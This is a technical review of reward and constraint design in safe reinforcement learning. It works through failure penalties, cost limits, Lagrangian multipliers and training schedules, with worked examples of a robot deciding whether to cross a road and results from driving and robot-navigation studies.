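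Even with these numbers, the trained planners kept the car moving, averaging between 2.7 and 3.2 m/s when Cai and Hsu tested them on new crowds. If the search finds a way to move with almost no risk of a collision, a small penalty for slowness is enough to make the car take it. The car can also brake to reduce the failure penalty, which depends on speed and is 1,500 for a collision at 1 m/s.

In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a car to drive at close to a desired speed on a simulated motorway. They chose the weights by trial and error. In discussing that choice, they warn that if the weight on the speed penalty is too small, the car will drive very slowly or even stay immobile.

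The chosen weight for collisions, 20, is 40 times the weight for speed, 0.5, but the two penalties can still be about the same size. The speed term is the square of the difference from the desired speed, and it applies every second. If speeds are in metres per second, a car travelling 6.5 m/s too slowly loses about 21 a second. A car at the edge of the zone that counts as a collision also loses 21 a second, 20 for the collision and 1 from a separate penalty for closeness. To compare two weights, a designer has to multiply each by the usual size of its term and by the number of steps on which it applies.

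### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues made such comparisons for published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten of them closely, and wrote to the papers' authors for missing details. Nine of the ten contained enough information for the calculation.

Knox and colleagues estimated the undiscounted return that each of the nine reward functions gives in three cases. In the first the car reaches its destination, in the second it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. They presumed that people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine functions ranked the crash higher. In those seven, the failure penalty was too small to cancel what the car gained by driving half the route instead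 of staying parked.

They then looked for the indifference point, using the condition

G(parked) = (1 − *p*) · G(success) + *p* · G(crash),

where G is the return of a trip and *p* is the probability of a crash. (Their own version uses the probability of success.) To make the result easier to judge, they converted it into a distance:

kilometres per collision = ((1 − *p*)/*p* + 0.5) × length of the route.

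The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half of the route the car covers before crashing. If a reward function ranks crashing above staying parked, it has no indifference point below 1, so even a certain crash is acceptable.

LeTS-Drive looks less strict by this measure than its 9,125 idle steps suggest. Suppose a trip takes five minutes at top speed, covering 1.8 km, and a collision ends it. The total penalty is 3,600 for staying parked, zero for a successful trip and 36,500 for a crash. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected penalty when the probability of a collision is about 0.099 per trip, or roughly one collision every 17 km.

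For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions. They also made a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. American society allows sober teenagers of that age to drive but forbids drunk driving, so the highest collision risk it accepts presumably lies somewhere between the two.

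None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenager. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager was acceptable under even the strictest of them. One of the nine came from a racing game, and the team said nobody should hold it to real-world standards. The audit also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. It therefore tested what the reward functions ranked highest, and the trained cars may have driven better or worse than that.

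How designers choose their weights may explain part of the result. Eight of the research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learner behaved satisfactorily. A penalty chosen this way depends on the learner and on how long it trained. Knox and colleagues also explore stating driving rewards in money, which would give delay and damage a common unit.

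### The objection that heavy penalties stop learning

Knox and colleagues raise an objection to their own test. If the penalty for failure is heavy, an agent that crashes often early in training can learn not to move at all. Jaeger and colleagues also warned of this.

Other experiments show that large safety penalties can disrupt learning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) varied the penalty for breaking a safety constraint in ordinary training and got the best return with a penalty of 0.1. Above 1, training did not converge, though this does not necessarily mean that the agent froze. Cai and Hsu could not use LeTS-Drive's reward directly for a policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its policy to increase its reward, because the collision penalties were too large and too rare.

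Cai and Hsu gave the learner a gentler reward instead. It earned up to 0.05 per step for speed and lost 1/(9*t*²), where *t* was the estimated time to a collision in seconds. At 0.33 seconds the loss is about 1, which cancels 20 steps at top speed. The learner still became very conservative, and they attributed this to frequent collision penalties, which kept it from discovering the benefit of speed. But a learner that drew on the planner's driving experience became too aggressive, so the size of the penalty cannot have been the only cause of the caution.

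Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can avoid the problem by starting with a competent policy or adding explicit shaping rewards. They also point out that no fixed penalty is both lenient enough for a beginner and strict enough for a good driver, so a penalty chosen to suit the learner would have to rise as its driving improved. The reward that defines the task should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest setting the true penalty according to the risk tolerance it implies and, if necessary, increasing the penalty gradually towards that value during training.

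Their reply seems right about where the problem belongs, though they did not test the gradual increase. If a designer lowers the penalty while the car is learning and never restores it, the trained car will still have a beginner's risk tolerance.

### Rewards published since the audit

Three years after the audit, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards still lacked standardisation and were often poorly formulated, and it called for a framework for validating them. Comparing crashing with staying parked takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but several newer reward functions do badly on this comparison.

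In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated driver earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. A collision does not end the episode, so a driver that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, while one that never moves scores 0. If a crash did prevent the driver from arriving, driving and staying still would have the same expected reward at a crash probability of 1/1.75, or 0.57. A crash in the simulator hurts nobody, but a designer who reused this reward for a real car would be accepting the same level of risk.

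*A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) sets the collision penalty at 5, the progress coefficient at 1.5 and the reward for arriving at 10. If progress is measured in metres, the reward for the first 3.4 m is enough to offset the collision penalty.

*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises the car by a constant 0.1 per step to stop it from standing still. The basic version of the reward also adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step and subtracts 200 for a collision. At the desired speed of 8 m/s on a straight road, the car gains 7.9 per step, so 26 steps of driving outweigh a crash. At that speed, the speed term is 80 times as large as the constant penalty. The experiments used a stricter version, which also subtracts up to 200 for each step on which a collision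 is close.

The weights do not always show how strongly a penalty discourages inaction, because that also depends on how often the penalty applies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for collisions. If the idling penalty applied at every step, two idle steps would be penalised more than a basic collision, but if it applied once per stop, even a long stop would be penalised less.

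Some reward terms encourage inaction. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists one in use that gives a small bonus for every step without a collision. Like the survival bonus in nuPlan, it also rewards a parked car, so it acts as a negative step penalty. At 0.1 per step, the robot at the kerb would receive a total bonus of 5 by never crossing.

### A penalty that guarantees the safest policy

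An indifference point depends on how much risk people will tolerate. *ROSARL* (2023) avoids that question by requiring the agent to minimise the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the rewards for the task. It proposes a formula for the reward at which this becomes the agent's best policy, called the Minmax penalty:

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · *D*/*C*}.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards the task can give in one step. *D*, the diameter, is the longest expected time to an ending among policies that eventually finish. *C*, the controllability, is the smallest non-zero difference a choice of policy can make to the probability of an unsafe ending.

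A short chain of states shows why the penalty has to be large enough. The agent loses 1 per step, and the unsafe exit is one step away while the safe exit is two steps away. If the unsafe exit has a penalty of 1, the agent loses 1 by taking it and 2 by walking to the safe exit, so it takes the unsafe exit. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the safe exit is better. With R_min = −1, R_max = 0, *D* = 2 and *C* = 1, the formula gives the same threshold, −2.

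The formula works because the less safe of two policies can gain at most (R_max − R_min)·*D* in extra task reward over *D* steps. That policy also raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least *C*, so a penalty of more than (R_max − R_min)·*D*/*C* lowers its expected return by more than the extra task reward could raise it. If actions have less influence over safety, *C* is smaller and the penalty has to be larger.

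In practice, the agent estimates the penalty from its value estimates as it learns. In a gridworld with lava, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a simulated navigation task, the agent failed far less often than agents trained with a cost limit, but it earned less reward. That task rewarded movement towards the goal, which gave the agent another reason not to stand still.

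*ROSARL* concedes that the method produces very cautious policies and treats all unsafe endings as equally bad. It suggests scaling the penalty by severity, so that breaking a vase would be penalised less than hitting a child.

### Why the guarantee leaves out freezing

The theorem assumes that a policy that never finishes has an infinitely bad return. An optimal policy must therefore reach some ending, and the proof relies on this from its first line. The proof therefore doesn't have to rule out standing still forever.

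The assumption is reasonable for a task with a step cost, no discounting and no time limit. In such a task, the kerb robot would have to cross eventually, and a large failure penalty would make it wait for the better gap. But the robot's episode ends after 50 steps. If a time-out counts as a safe ending, the safest policy is to stay on the kerb until then.

Suppose the step cost is 0.5. R_min is then −0.5, R_max is about 10 and *D* is 50. Among the robot's three policies, the smallest difference in collision probability is 0.008. The formula gives

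(−0.5 − 10) × 50/0.008 = −65,625.

With that penalty, staying put scores −25, waiting for the better gap scores about −785 and crossing now scores about −1,305. The robot therefore freezes, which minimises its accidents as the theorem guarantees. A much smaller failure penalty would have the same effect, since at this step cost anything above about 2,280 keeps the robot on the kerb.

A larger step cost does not help, because the Minmax penalty grows with it. Adding 1 to *w* improves the score for waiting and crossing by 35 relative to staying put. It also adds 1 × 50/0.008, or 6,250, to the failure penalty. At a collision probability of 0.012, that lowers the robot's expected score by 75.

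Discounting breaks the assumption even without a time limit, because it makes the total penalty for never moving finite. With γ at 0.99 and a penalty of 0.5 per step, that total is 50, and the robot never crosses if the failure penalty is above about 5,000. According to the 2023 paper, designers can convert discounted tasks into the kind it covers. The usual conversion gives the episode a small chance of ending at every step, so an agent that stands still eventually finishes without any risk.

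A later version, the poster *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), replaced the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound. It also showed that accurately estimating the smallest sufficient penalty is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. The poster describes its agents as still solving the task when this does not compromise safety, but for the robot at the kerb, crossing always compromises safety.

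*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) reduced the method to one rule, in which the penalty for an unsafe transition is the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far for any state. The designer therefore does not have to tune this penalty. But adding a per-step penalty to get the agent moving is also likely to increase the penalty for unsafe transitions, because it usually lowers the value of a state far from any ending more than that of a state close to the goal.

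## Encouraging progress under a fixed safety limit

When a cost limit replaces the failure penalty, an inaction penalty can do less to make the agent accept risk, but it can still cause harm during training.

### The limit and its multiplier

Let J_R(π) be the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total safety cost. In a constrained Markov decision process, the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ *d*,

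where *d* is the cost limit. The Lagrangian method, a common way of solving this, turns the limit back into a price. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − *d*),

where λ, the multiplier, is the price per unit of cost. If λ stayed fixed, this would be an ordinary reward with a failure penalty of λ. But the algorithm adjusts λ as the agent learns. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the usual update:

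λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − *d*)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the agent is under it. With a fixed penalty, as *SafeDojo* (2026) points out, behaviour that earns a lot can remain the favourite even when it breaks the limit.

How the multiplier is updated matters when accidents are rare. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) added 0.01 to the multiplier after each episode that broke the limit and subtracted 0.01 after every other episode. Under this rule, the multiplier levels off above zero only when half the episodes break the limit, so a robot that collided in 12 of 1,000 crossings would drive it to zero.

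When standing still is harmless, it meets any safety limit. Once λ is high enough, every policy that risks an accident scores lower than standing still, so the agent falls back on doing nothing.

### The crossing under a limit of 0.01

Suppose the designer of the robot at the kerb replaces the penalty of 1,000 with a limit of 0.01 on the probability of a collision. A collision has a cost of 1, so the expected cost equals the collision probability.

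| Policy | Expected return | Collision probability | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 9.8 | 0.02 | No |
| Wait for a better gap, then cross | 9.88 | 0.012 | No |
| Never cross | 0 | 0 | Yes |

If the limit applies to each run, so that the robot may never set off at a risk above 0.01, it rules out both crossings whatever the step cost. A step cost of 0.5 lowers the robot's score from 0 to −25, but the robot still stays on the kerb. To cross, it needs a safer route or a looser limit.

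The standard definition applies the limit to the average over runs, which lets the robot mix policies. If it waits for the better gap and crosses in a fraction *q* of runs, staying put in the rest, its collision probability is 0.012*q*. This reaches the limit of 0.01 when *q* is 5/6, for an expected return of about 8.23. Crossing at once in half the runs would also reach the limit, but with an expected return of only 4.9. The best policy is therefore to wait for the better gap and cross in five runs out of six.

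The robot randomly abandons one delivery in six at the kerb, although the road is no more dangerous on those runs. On the other five it takes a risk of 0.012, which is above the stated limit. An operator who answers for the total number of collisions might accept this, but a driver on that road would have reason to prefer a limit on each run.

Averages can hide large differences between runs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the PPO algorithm, on a simulated car that had to reach goals. Over 1,200 test episodes, 20.8% exceeded the cost limit, and most of these exceeded four times the limit (13.2% of all episodes).

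### How the multiplier absorbs a step cost

For the robot to cross in some runs and stay put in others, the two must score the same, since otherwise it would always choose the better one. With a step cost of *w*, waiting and then crossing scores 9.88 + 35*w* more than staying put, before the price of collisions. It also adds 0.012 to the collision probability. The two therefore tie when

λ = (9.88 + 35*w*)/0.012,

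which is about 823 with no step cost and 2,282 with a step cost of 0.5. The limit has not changed, so the robot still crosses in five runs out of six. The multiplier has absorbed the step cost, and the extra pressure to move buys no extra risk.

The result is different if the limit leaves some slack. With a limit of 0.015 and no step cost, the robot waits for the gap and crosses in every run, with 12 collisions per thousand. Any step cost above 0.008 makes crossing at once more attractive than waiting. The robot then crosses at once in three runs out of eight, which raises collisions to 15 per thousand. This is within the limit the designer set, but the designer may not have intended to allow extra collisions just to save ten steps on some trips.

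A step cost can also cause violations while the multiplier is still rising. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 10,000, and in each round of training the robot adopts the best policy for the current λ. Without a step cost, it waits and crosses in every run, so λ rises by 10,000 × 0.002, or 20, per round. After 42 rounds λ is 840, and the robot stops crossing. With a step cost of 0.5, it crosses at once for 7 rounds, then waits for the gap and crosses for another 80. If each round has 1,000 attempts, the robot has 230 collisions more than the limit allows before it first stops, compared with 84 without the step cost. The difference arises because λ has to rise further before the robot stops, which takes more excess collisions.

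After the first stop, a round without crossings lowers λ by 100, and the next five rounds, with crossings, each raise it by 20. The robot therefore crosses in five rounds out of six, and its average collision probability over a cycle is exactly 0.01. But no single round produces the mixed policy, so if the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, the robot will either always cross, at a risk above the limit, or never cross.

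Belouadah and colleagues describe the same lag in real learners, which behave unsafely while the multiplier is small and too cautiously once it has grown large. Their algorithm, CSPO, adds an extra amount to the multiplier whenever the policy exceeds the limit. This amount is larger when the excess is large or when the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. It drops to zero once the policy is back within the limit, so it speeds up recovery without changing the problem's solution.

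Many algorithms also cap the multiplier, and a step cost can push the required value above the cap. With a cap of 1,000, any step cost above about 0.061 would leave the robot permanently crossing in every run, with 12 collisions per thousand instead of 10. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average measured cost ends up no higher than the limit as long as its multiplier stays below the cap. It adds that this does not make any individual policy or episode safe.

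### Hard and soft limits in HASARD

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tests agents under both kinds of limit in six tasks built on the video game Doom. The agent sees the game's screen and has a minute per episode for tasks such as collecting health items while avoiding harmful ones. In the soft setting, it is allowed a set amount of unsafe behaviour. In the hard setting, the limit is zero, and a violation either ends the episode or destroys most of the agent's progress. For example, an agent that touches lava dies, and one that picks up too many weapons drops them all.

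The table gives average rewards on the easiest level, with costs in brackets. The cost-penalised agent subtracts costs from its reward at a fixed weight. Costs have different scales in different tasks.

| Task | Lagrangian, soft | Lagrangian, hard | Cost-penalised, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.51 (52.41) | 0.01 (0.00) | 5.19 (0.03) |
| Volcanic Venture | 42.40 (52.00) | 1.15 (12.49) | 0.65 (15.83) |
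| Remedy Rush | 36.37 (5.25) | 0.01 (0.19) | 0.01 (0.21) |
| Collateral Damage | 29.09 (5.61) | 0.15 (0.54) | 0.47 (0.55) |
| Precipice Plunge | 147.24 (44.96) | 194.4 (0.65) | 37.00 (10.00) |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 21.49 (5.62) | 0.03 (0.13) | 0.67 (0.87) |

Under hard limits, the Lagrangian agent earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks, and the cost-penalised agent earned almost none in four. The agents did not necessarily stand still, however. In Volcanic Venture, for instance, both still incurred costs by touching lava.

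The cause also differs from the one in the kerb example. Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid costs, so a limit of zero does not rule out useful behaviour. They attribute the low rewards to exploration: risky attempts had such severe consequences that the agents became too cautious to discover anything better. A looser limit might get such an agent to act, but it would also permit violations that a better-trained agent would not need. They suggest gradually lowering the limit to zero during training, but left this for future work.

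In Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down a cave and earns a reward for every bit of depth it gains, whereas in the other tasks moving towards a target earns nothing. On the easiest level, each stair is 24 units high and only falls of more than 96 units do damage, so the agent can earn reward immediately by taking small, safe steps. This progress reward may be why the Lagrangian agent learned a safe route, though the experiment did not isolate its effect. The cost-penalised agent did not learn a safe route despite the progress reward. It collected a small reward for its first leap and then ended the episode by falling.

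A fixed cost weight was hard to choose even in the soft setting. In Remedy Rush, the cost-penalised agent's average reward fell from 94.94 at a weight of 0.1 to 57.04 at 0.5, 18.30 at 1 and 0.00 at 2. In Precipice Plunge, raising the weight from 1 to 2 hardly changed the reward. A weight that makes an agent careful in one task can therefore stop it doing anything useful in another.

The multiplier removes the need to choose a weight, but the basic Lagrangian agent often had the lowest rewards in the soft setting. PPOPID, a version that adjusts the multiplier using the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the trend, consistently met the limits and most often earned more than the other methods. Maps of its movements in Remedy Rush show that it first explored at random and then collected greedily. It next restricted its movements to bring its costs under the limit, and later earned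 high rewards within that limit, so a cautious phase during training is not always permanent.

### Reading return and cost together

Safety Gymnasium is a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and researchers commonly set the cost limit at 25. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which the cost is 1 for each step where the robot hits a vase, makes one move too fast or is inside a hazard zone. A limit of 25 therefore allows these violations on 2.5% of steps, on average.

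The robot also earns reward for approaching its goal and, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains, can end up with a negative total if it moves far enough away. A robot that never moves earns about zero reward and, unless something runs into it, has about zero cost. Freezing should therefore produce a low return and a low cost. A low return with a cost near 25 means the robot is using up its safety allowance without making much progress.

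Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods. The table gives return, then cost, for four of them in three navigation tasks. Each figure is an average over the end of training in five runs, excluding extreme values. CPO restricts each policy update to a region where the limit is predicted to hold, and CPPO-PID adjusts its multiplier in the same way as PPOPID.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointButton |
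|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.79 / 23.7 | 27.11 / 24.0 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.78 / 22.0 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 9.05 / 24.1 |
| CPO | 22.58 / 26.9 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 7.02 / 25.0 |
| CPPO-PID | 6.36 / 25.1 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 1.39 / 24.0 |

PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return of the four in CarGoal, but its cost exceeded the limit. CPPO-PID had a far lower return than the others at a similar cost, so freezing alone does not explain its poor results. These results are surprising because this kind of multiplier did best in HASARD, and they suggest that a method's ranking in one benchmark is a poor guide to its ranking in another. The team that developed CSPO reported its lead. In a later comparison with the same limit, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* had the highest average return in both goal-reaching tasks but did worse than other methods with two of the running robots.

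In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), RLSF had both the lowest return and the lowest cost of the four methods, which looks more like excessive caution. RLSF had to learn what counted as unsafe, while PPO-Lagrangian had the true cost function and settled near the limit. A learned constraint stricter than the designer intended would produce this pattern.

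Rewarding an agent for staying far below the limit can also make it too cautious. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to get past a pond but stays so far from the water that it never reaches its goal. They kept some incentive to stay below the limit because it made training more stable, but capped it. If *x* is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is *x* above the limit and α(exp(*x*/α) − 1) below it. The second expression never falls below −α, so extra caution soon adds almost no reward. In two running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 brought higher rewards but frequent violations.

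### Making progress itself a constraint

Another option is to make progress a constraint. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) did this for two Lagrangian learners used for comparison, by assigning a cost to any episode that did not end at the goal. An agent that stands still away from the goal then breaks the constraint in every episode, so inaction is no longer the fallback. The constraint still applies to an average, so an agent can satisfy it while failing in some runs.

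*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker kind of constraint, which forbids the agent from undoing what it has already achieved. A behaviour tree is a set of conditions that a robot checks at every step to decide which of its controllers acts. In the paper's simulated warehouse, a robot moves to an item, grasps it, carries it to a destination and puts it down, while avoiding a moving forklift. If the robot drops the item on the way, the tree sends it back to pick it up again.

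The method first learns to estimate, for each action, whether the robot could still avoid falling back to an earlier stage. It then trains each controller with the bad actions removed. In a simpler test world, an agent that stepped onto a slope slid uncontrollably into an unsafe area. Because the estimate looks several steps ahead, the method ruled out stepping onto the slope as well as entering the area.

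The team ran 1,000 test episodes for each approach.

| Training | Success | Time-out | Other failure | Lost the item | Unsafe near the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 3% | 19% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| Penalty for undoing progress | 83% | 1% | 16% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Constraints added after training | 44% | 31% | 25% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Constraints during training | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 19.3% |

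Adding the constraints after training raised time-outs from 3% to 31%. Rietz and colleagues explain that a controller might have learned to finish by dropping the item from too high. When the constraint blocked that action, the controller had no other way to finish and timed out, much as a safety filter can leave a robot stuck at an obstacle. When they added the constraints to controllers trained with the penalty, time-outs stayed at 1%, presumably because those controllers already dropped the item much less often.

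These constraints cannot prevent freezing on their own, because a robot that holds an item and never moves undoes nothing. In the terms used for computer programs, they are safety properties. To guarantee that the robot will finish, the theorem behind the method also requires each controller to leave its stage within a bounded time, which the constraints do not enforce. In the warehouse, the incentive to move on came from progress rewards and a small penalty for each step.

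### When progress and safety conflict

The warehouse tree first checks whether the robot is safe from the forklift. If not, it triggers an emergency stop, however close the robot is to finishing. This order gives safety priority over finishing, but it does not make stopping safe, since the forklift keeps moving.

The learned constraints also do not fully preserve the order of the conditions. The estimator learns only whether a state lies inside the allowed set. Dropping the item and getting too close to the forklift both take the robot out of that set, so both get the same label. If the robot could avoid the forklift only by dropping the item, the estimator would give it no reason to prefer that to a collision. To make the robot drop the item in such a case, a designer would need a separate estimate for safety.

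With two averaged constraints, the outcome can depend on settings that have nothing to do with the designer's priorities. Suppose the robot at the kerb must cross in at least 90% of runs and collide in at most 1%. No policy can meet both constraints, because keeping collisions to 1% limits successful crossings to about 82%. A Lagrangian algorithm with a multiplier for each constraint would keep raising both multipliers.

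If each multiplier has a ceiling of 1,000, the safety multiplier reaches it and stops rising. The progress multiplier, which adds to the reward for a successful crossing, then has to reach only about 2.1 to make crossing worthwhile again. On average, the robot crosses often enough to meet the 90% target but exceeds the safety limit, with about 11 collisions per thousand runs. To make the safety limit hold instead, without lowering the ceiling on progress, the designer would have to raise the ceiling on safety to about 83,000.

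A designer can avoid this conflict by ranking safety above progress. The algorithm would first discard every policy that breaks the safety limit, then choose the remaining policy that makes the most progress. On this road the robot would again cross in five runs out of six and miss the 90% target. The designer could then lower the target or find the robot a safer place to cross.

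## Training an agent that has learned to stay put

A robot can stay on the kerb even though its rewards and its cost limit both allow a safe crossing. It may have had accidents early in training, stopped trying to cross, and so never learned to do it safely.

### How early accidents trap a learner

Suppose a skilled robot could cross a certain road with a collision probability of 0.001. With the usual reward of 10 for crossing and penalty of 1,000 for failure, crossing would have an expected value of 8.99, compared with 0 for staying put. But a beginner on this road collides in one attempt out of ten.

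The robot keeps an estimated value for each option. Both estimates start at 0, and after each attempt the robot moves that option's estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. If its first crossing ends in a collision, the estimate for crossing drops to −100. One successful crossing then raises it only to −89, and the robot would need 23 in a row to bring it above 0.

The robot is unlikely to get those successes. It values staying put at 0 and crossing at −100, so it crosses only when it tries something at random, as most learners occasionally do. If it crosses in one episode out of 20, it needs about 460 episodes to make 23 crossings. A beginner has about a 9% chance of making them all without a collision, and the first collision would lower its estimate for crossing by at least 90.

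The estimate of −100 is close, because crossing is worth −91 to a robot that collides one time in ten. With practice the robot would collide less often, but the low estimate keeps it from practising.

A learner that uses a neural network can be worse off, because one accident may also lower its estimates for states that merely look similar. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, showed this in Island Navigation, a gridworld where an agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and stepping into water brings a penalty and ends the episode. They picked one of four layouts at random for each episode so that the agent could not simply memorise a route. The agent saw an image of the grid and learned with DQN, a version of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network.

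The agent explored at first, but its estimates sank to a similar low level everywhere, including in cells far from the water. It ended up shuttling between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit ended the episode. (It had no action for staying in place, so this was the closest it could come to standing still.)

Mani and colleagues then gave another agent its distance from the nearest water as an extra input. This agent learned low values for cells next to water and high values for cells three steps away. It kept exploring and found the best policy. Both agents had the same rewards, so the first agent's stalling came from how it learned. Large mini-batches also made the Roach cars stand still, so accidents are not the only cause of such stalls.

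### Learning the distance to danger

A real robot's exact distance from danger is rarely known, so Mani and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate it. Their steps-to-cost model takes a state and returns a probability for each possible number of steps before the agent reaches an unsafe state.

The training data come from the agent's own episodes. If an episode ends in an accident, each state is labelled with the number of actions from that state to the accident. If the episode ends safely, every state is labelled with the longest distance the model covers, which was 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. For example, if the agent has passed through a state four times, with an accident two steps later three times and no accident the other time, the model should give a probability of about 75% to two steps and 25% to the longest distance.

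The agent receives these probabilities alongside its normal inputs. An accident can then teach it that being two steps from danger is bad, without making everything else look bad. The model learns from the agent's recent policies as well as its current one, so it covers more states. A version that learned only from the current policy helped less, and a single number for the current policy's risk of failure did not help.

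Mani and colleagues added the model to four constrained learning algorithms and tested them on four simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand without dropping it, driving in traffic, and the navigation tasks PointGoal and PointButton. The table shows the results for two of the algorithms. CRPO switches between updates that raise the reward and updates that reduce the cost.

| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with model | CRPO | CRPO with model |
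|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen: return | 4,154 | 7,176 | 7,893 | 8,800 |
| Pen: drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| Driving: success rate | 9% | 47% | 22% | 53% |
| Driving: cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 | 2,966 | 2,889 |
| PointGoal: return | 6.25 | 11.63 | 7.49 | 10.49 |
| PointGoal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| PointButton: return | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.47 | 3.12 |
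| PointButton: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.53 |

With the model, all four algorithms had better average performance and safety on every task. But runs differed widely. The 47% success rate in driving, for example, has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. The robot hand still dropped the pen thousands of times while learning, so the method would not make it safe to train a real robot from scratch. Mani and colleagues add that the model does not detect distant dangers. If a robot enters a long single-track road that leads to an unsafe state, the model rates the entrance as safe, although the robot may already be unable to avoid the danger.

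In an appendix, they lowered CPO's cost limit in the pen task. A dropped pen costs 1 and can happen only once per episode, so a limit of 0.01 allows about one drop per hundred episodes. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often but became more cautious. At 0.01 it learned nothing about the task and stopped moving. They attribute this to early penalties, though the limit may instead have been too strict for any useful policy to meet. Their main experiments used a limit of 0.1 for this task.

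They also tried resetting the DQN agent during training, which other researchers had proposed as a way to weaken the influence of early experience. The resets caused many more failures and did not improve performance much.

### Raising the penalty gradually

Roboticists have used schedules like the one Knox and colleagues suggested, in which the failure penalty rises to its true value during training. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that had to follow a commanded velocity but could learn to stand still instead, because that reduced several of its penalties. The team multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose steadily from 0 to 1, so that the robot first learned to move at all and then to move well.

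A fixed penalty can be too low or too high. In *OptLayer* (2017), a simulated robot arm never learned to avoid an obstacle when the penalty for a collision was 20. With a penalty of 1,000, it had fewer collisions but explored less. Raising the penalty gradually lets the learner practise under a low penalty before it faces a high one.

The agent may learn behaviour under the low penalty that it later fails to unlearn. With a failure penalty of 100, the kerb robot's indifference point is 10/110, or about 0.09, so it would practise using gaps that the full penalty makes unacceptable. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar case. Simulated pedestrians trained first with a simple penalty for speeding and then with a penalty for energy use, which in effect penalised collisions more heavily. This worked best in every scenario except one with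 an approaching car, where the pedestrians first learned to dash in front of the car and the later reward did not produce efficient behaviour.

The agent's value estimates also go out of date when the penalty changes. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced its collision penalty only after the agent had learned the task without obstacles, then raised it gradually. It warns that the agent could end up with a poor policy because its estimates have to keep adjusting to the changing penalty.

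### Tightening the limit gradually

A cost limit can start loose and tighten in the same way, as Tomilin and colleagues suggested for the hard limits in HASARD. The designer can work out in advance how many accidents the schedule allows. If the limit on the kerb robot's collision probability falls steadily from 0.1 to 0.01 over 10,000 attempts, the schedule allows about 550 collisions, compared with 100 under a fixed limit of 0.01. The real number may be higher because the multiplier takes time to adjust to each new limit.

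Abrupt changes seem to work less well than smooth ones. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with interventions that help it recover, and compared schedules for the radius that governs them. When the radius changed linearly, the robot earned an average reward of 2,938 and fell 1,058 times. When it changed in four jumps, the average reward was 1,601 and the robot fell 5,796 times. When it was fixed at its final value from the start, the average reward was 305 and the robot fell 30,305 times. This evidence is only indirect, because the schedule was for interventions rather than a cost limit.

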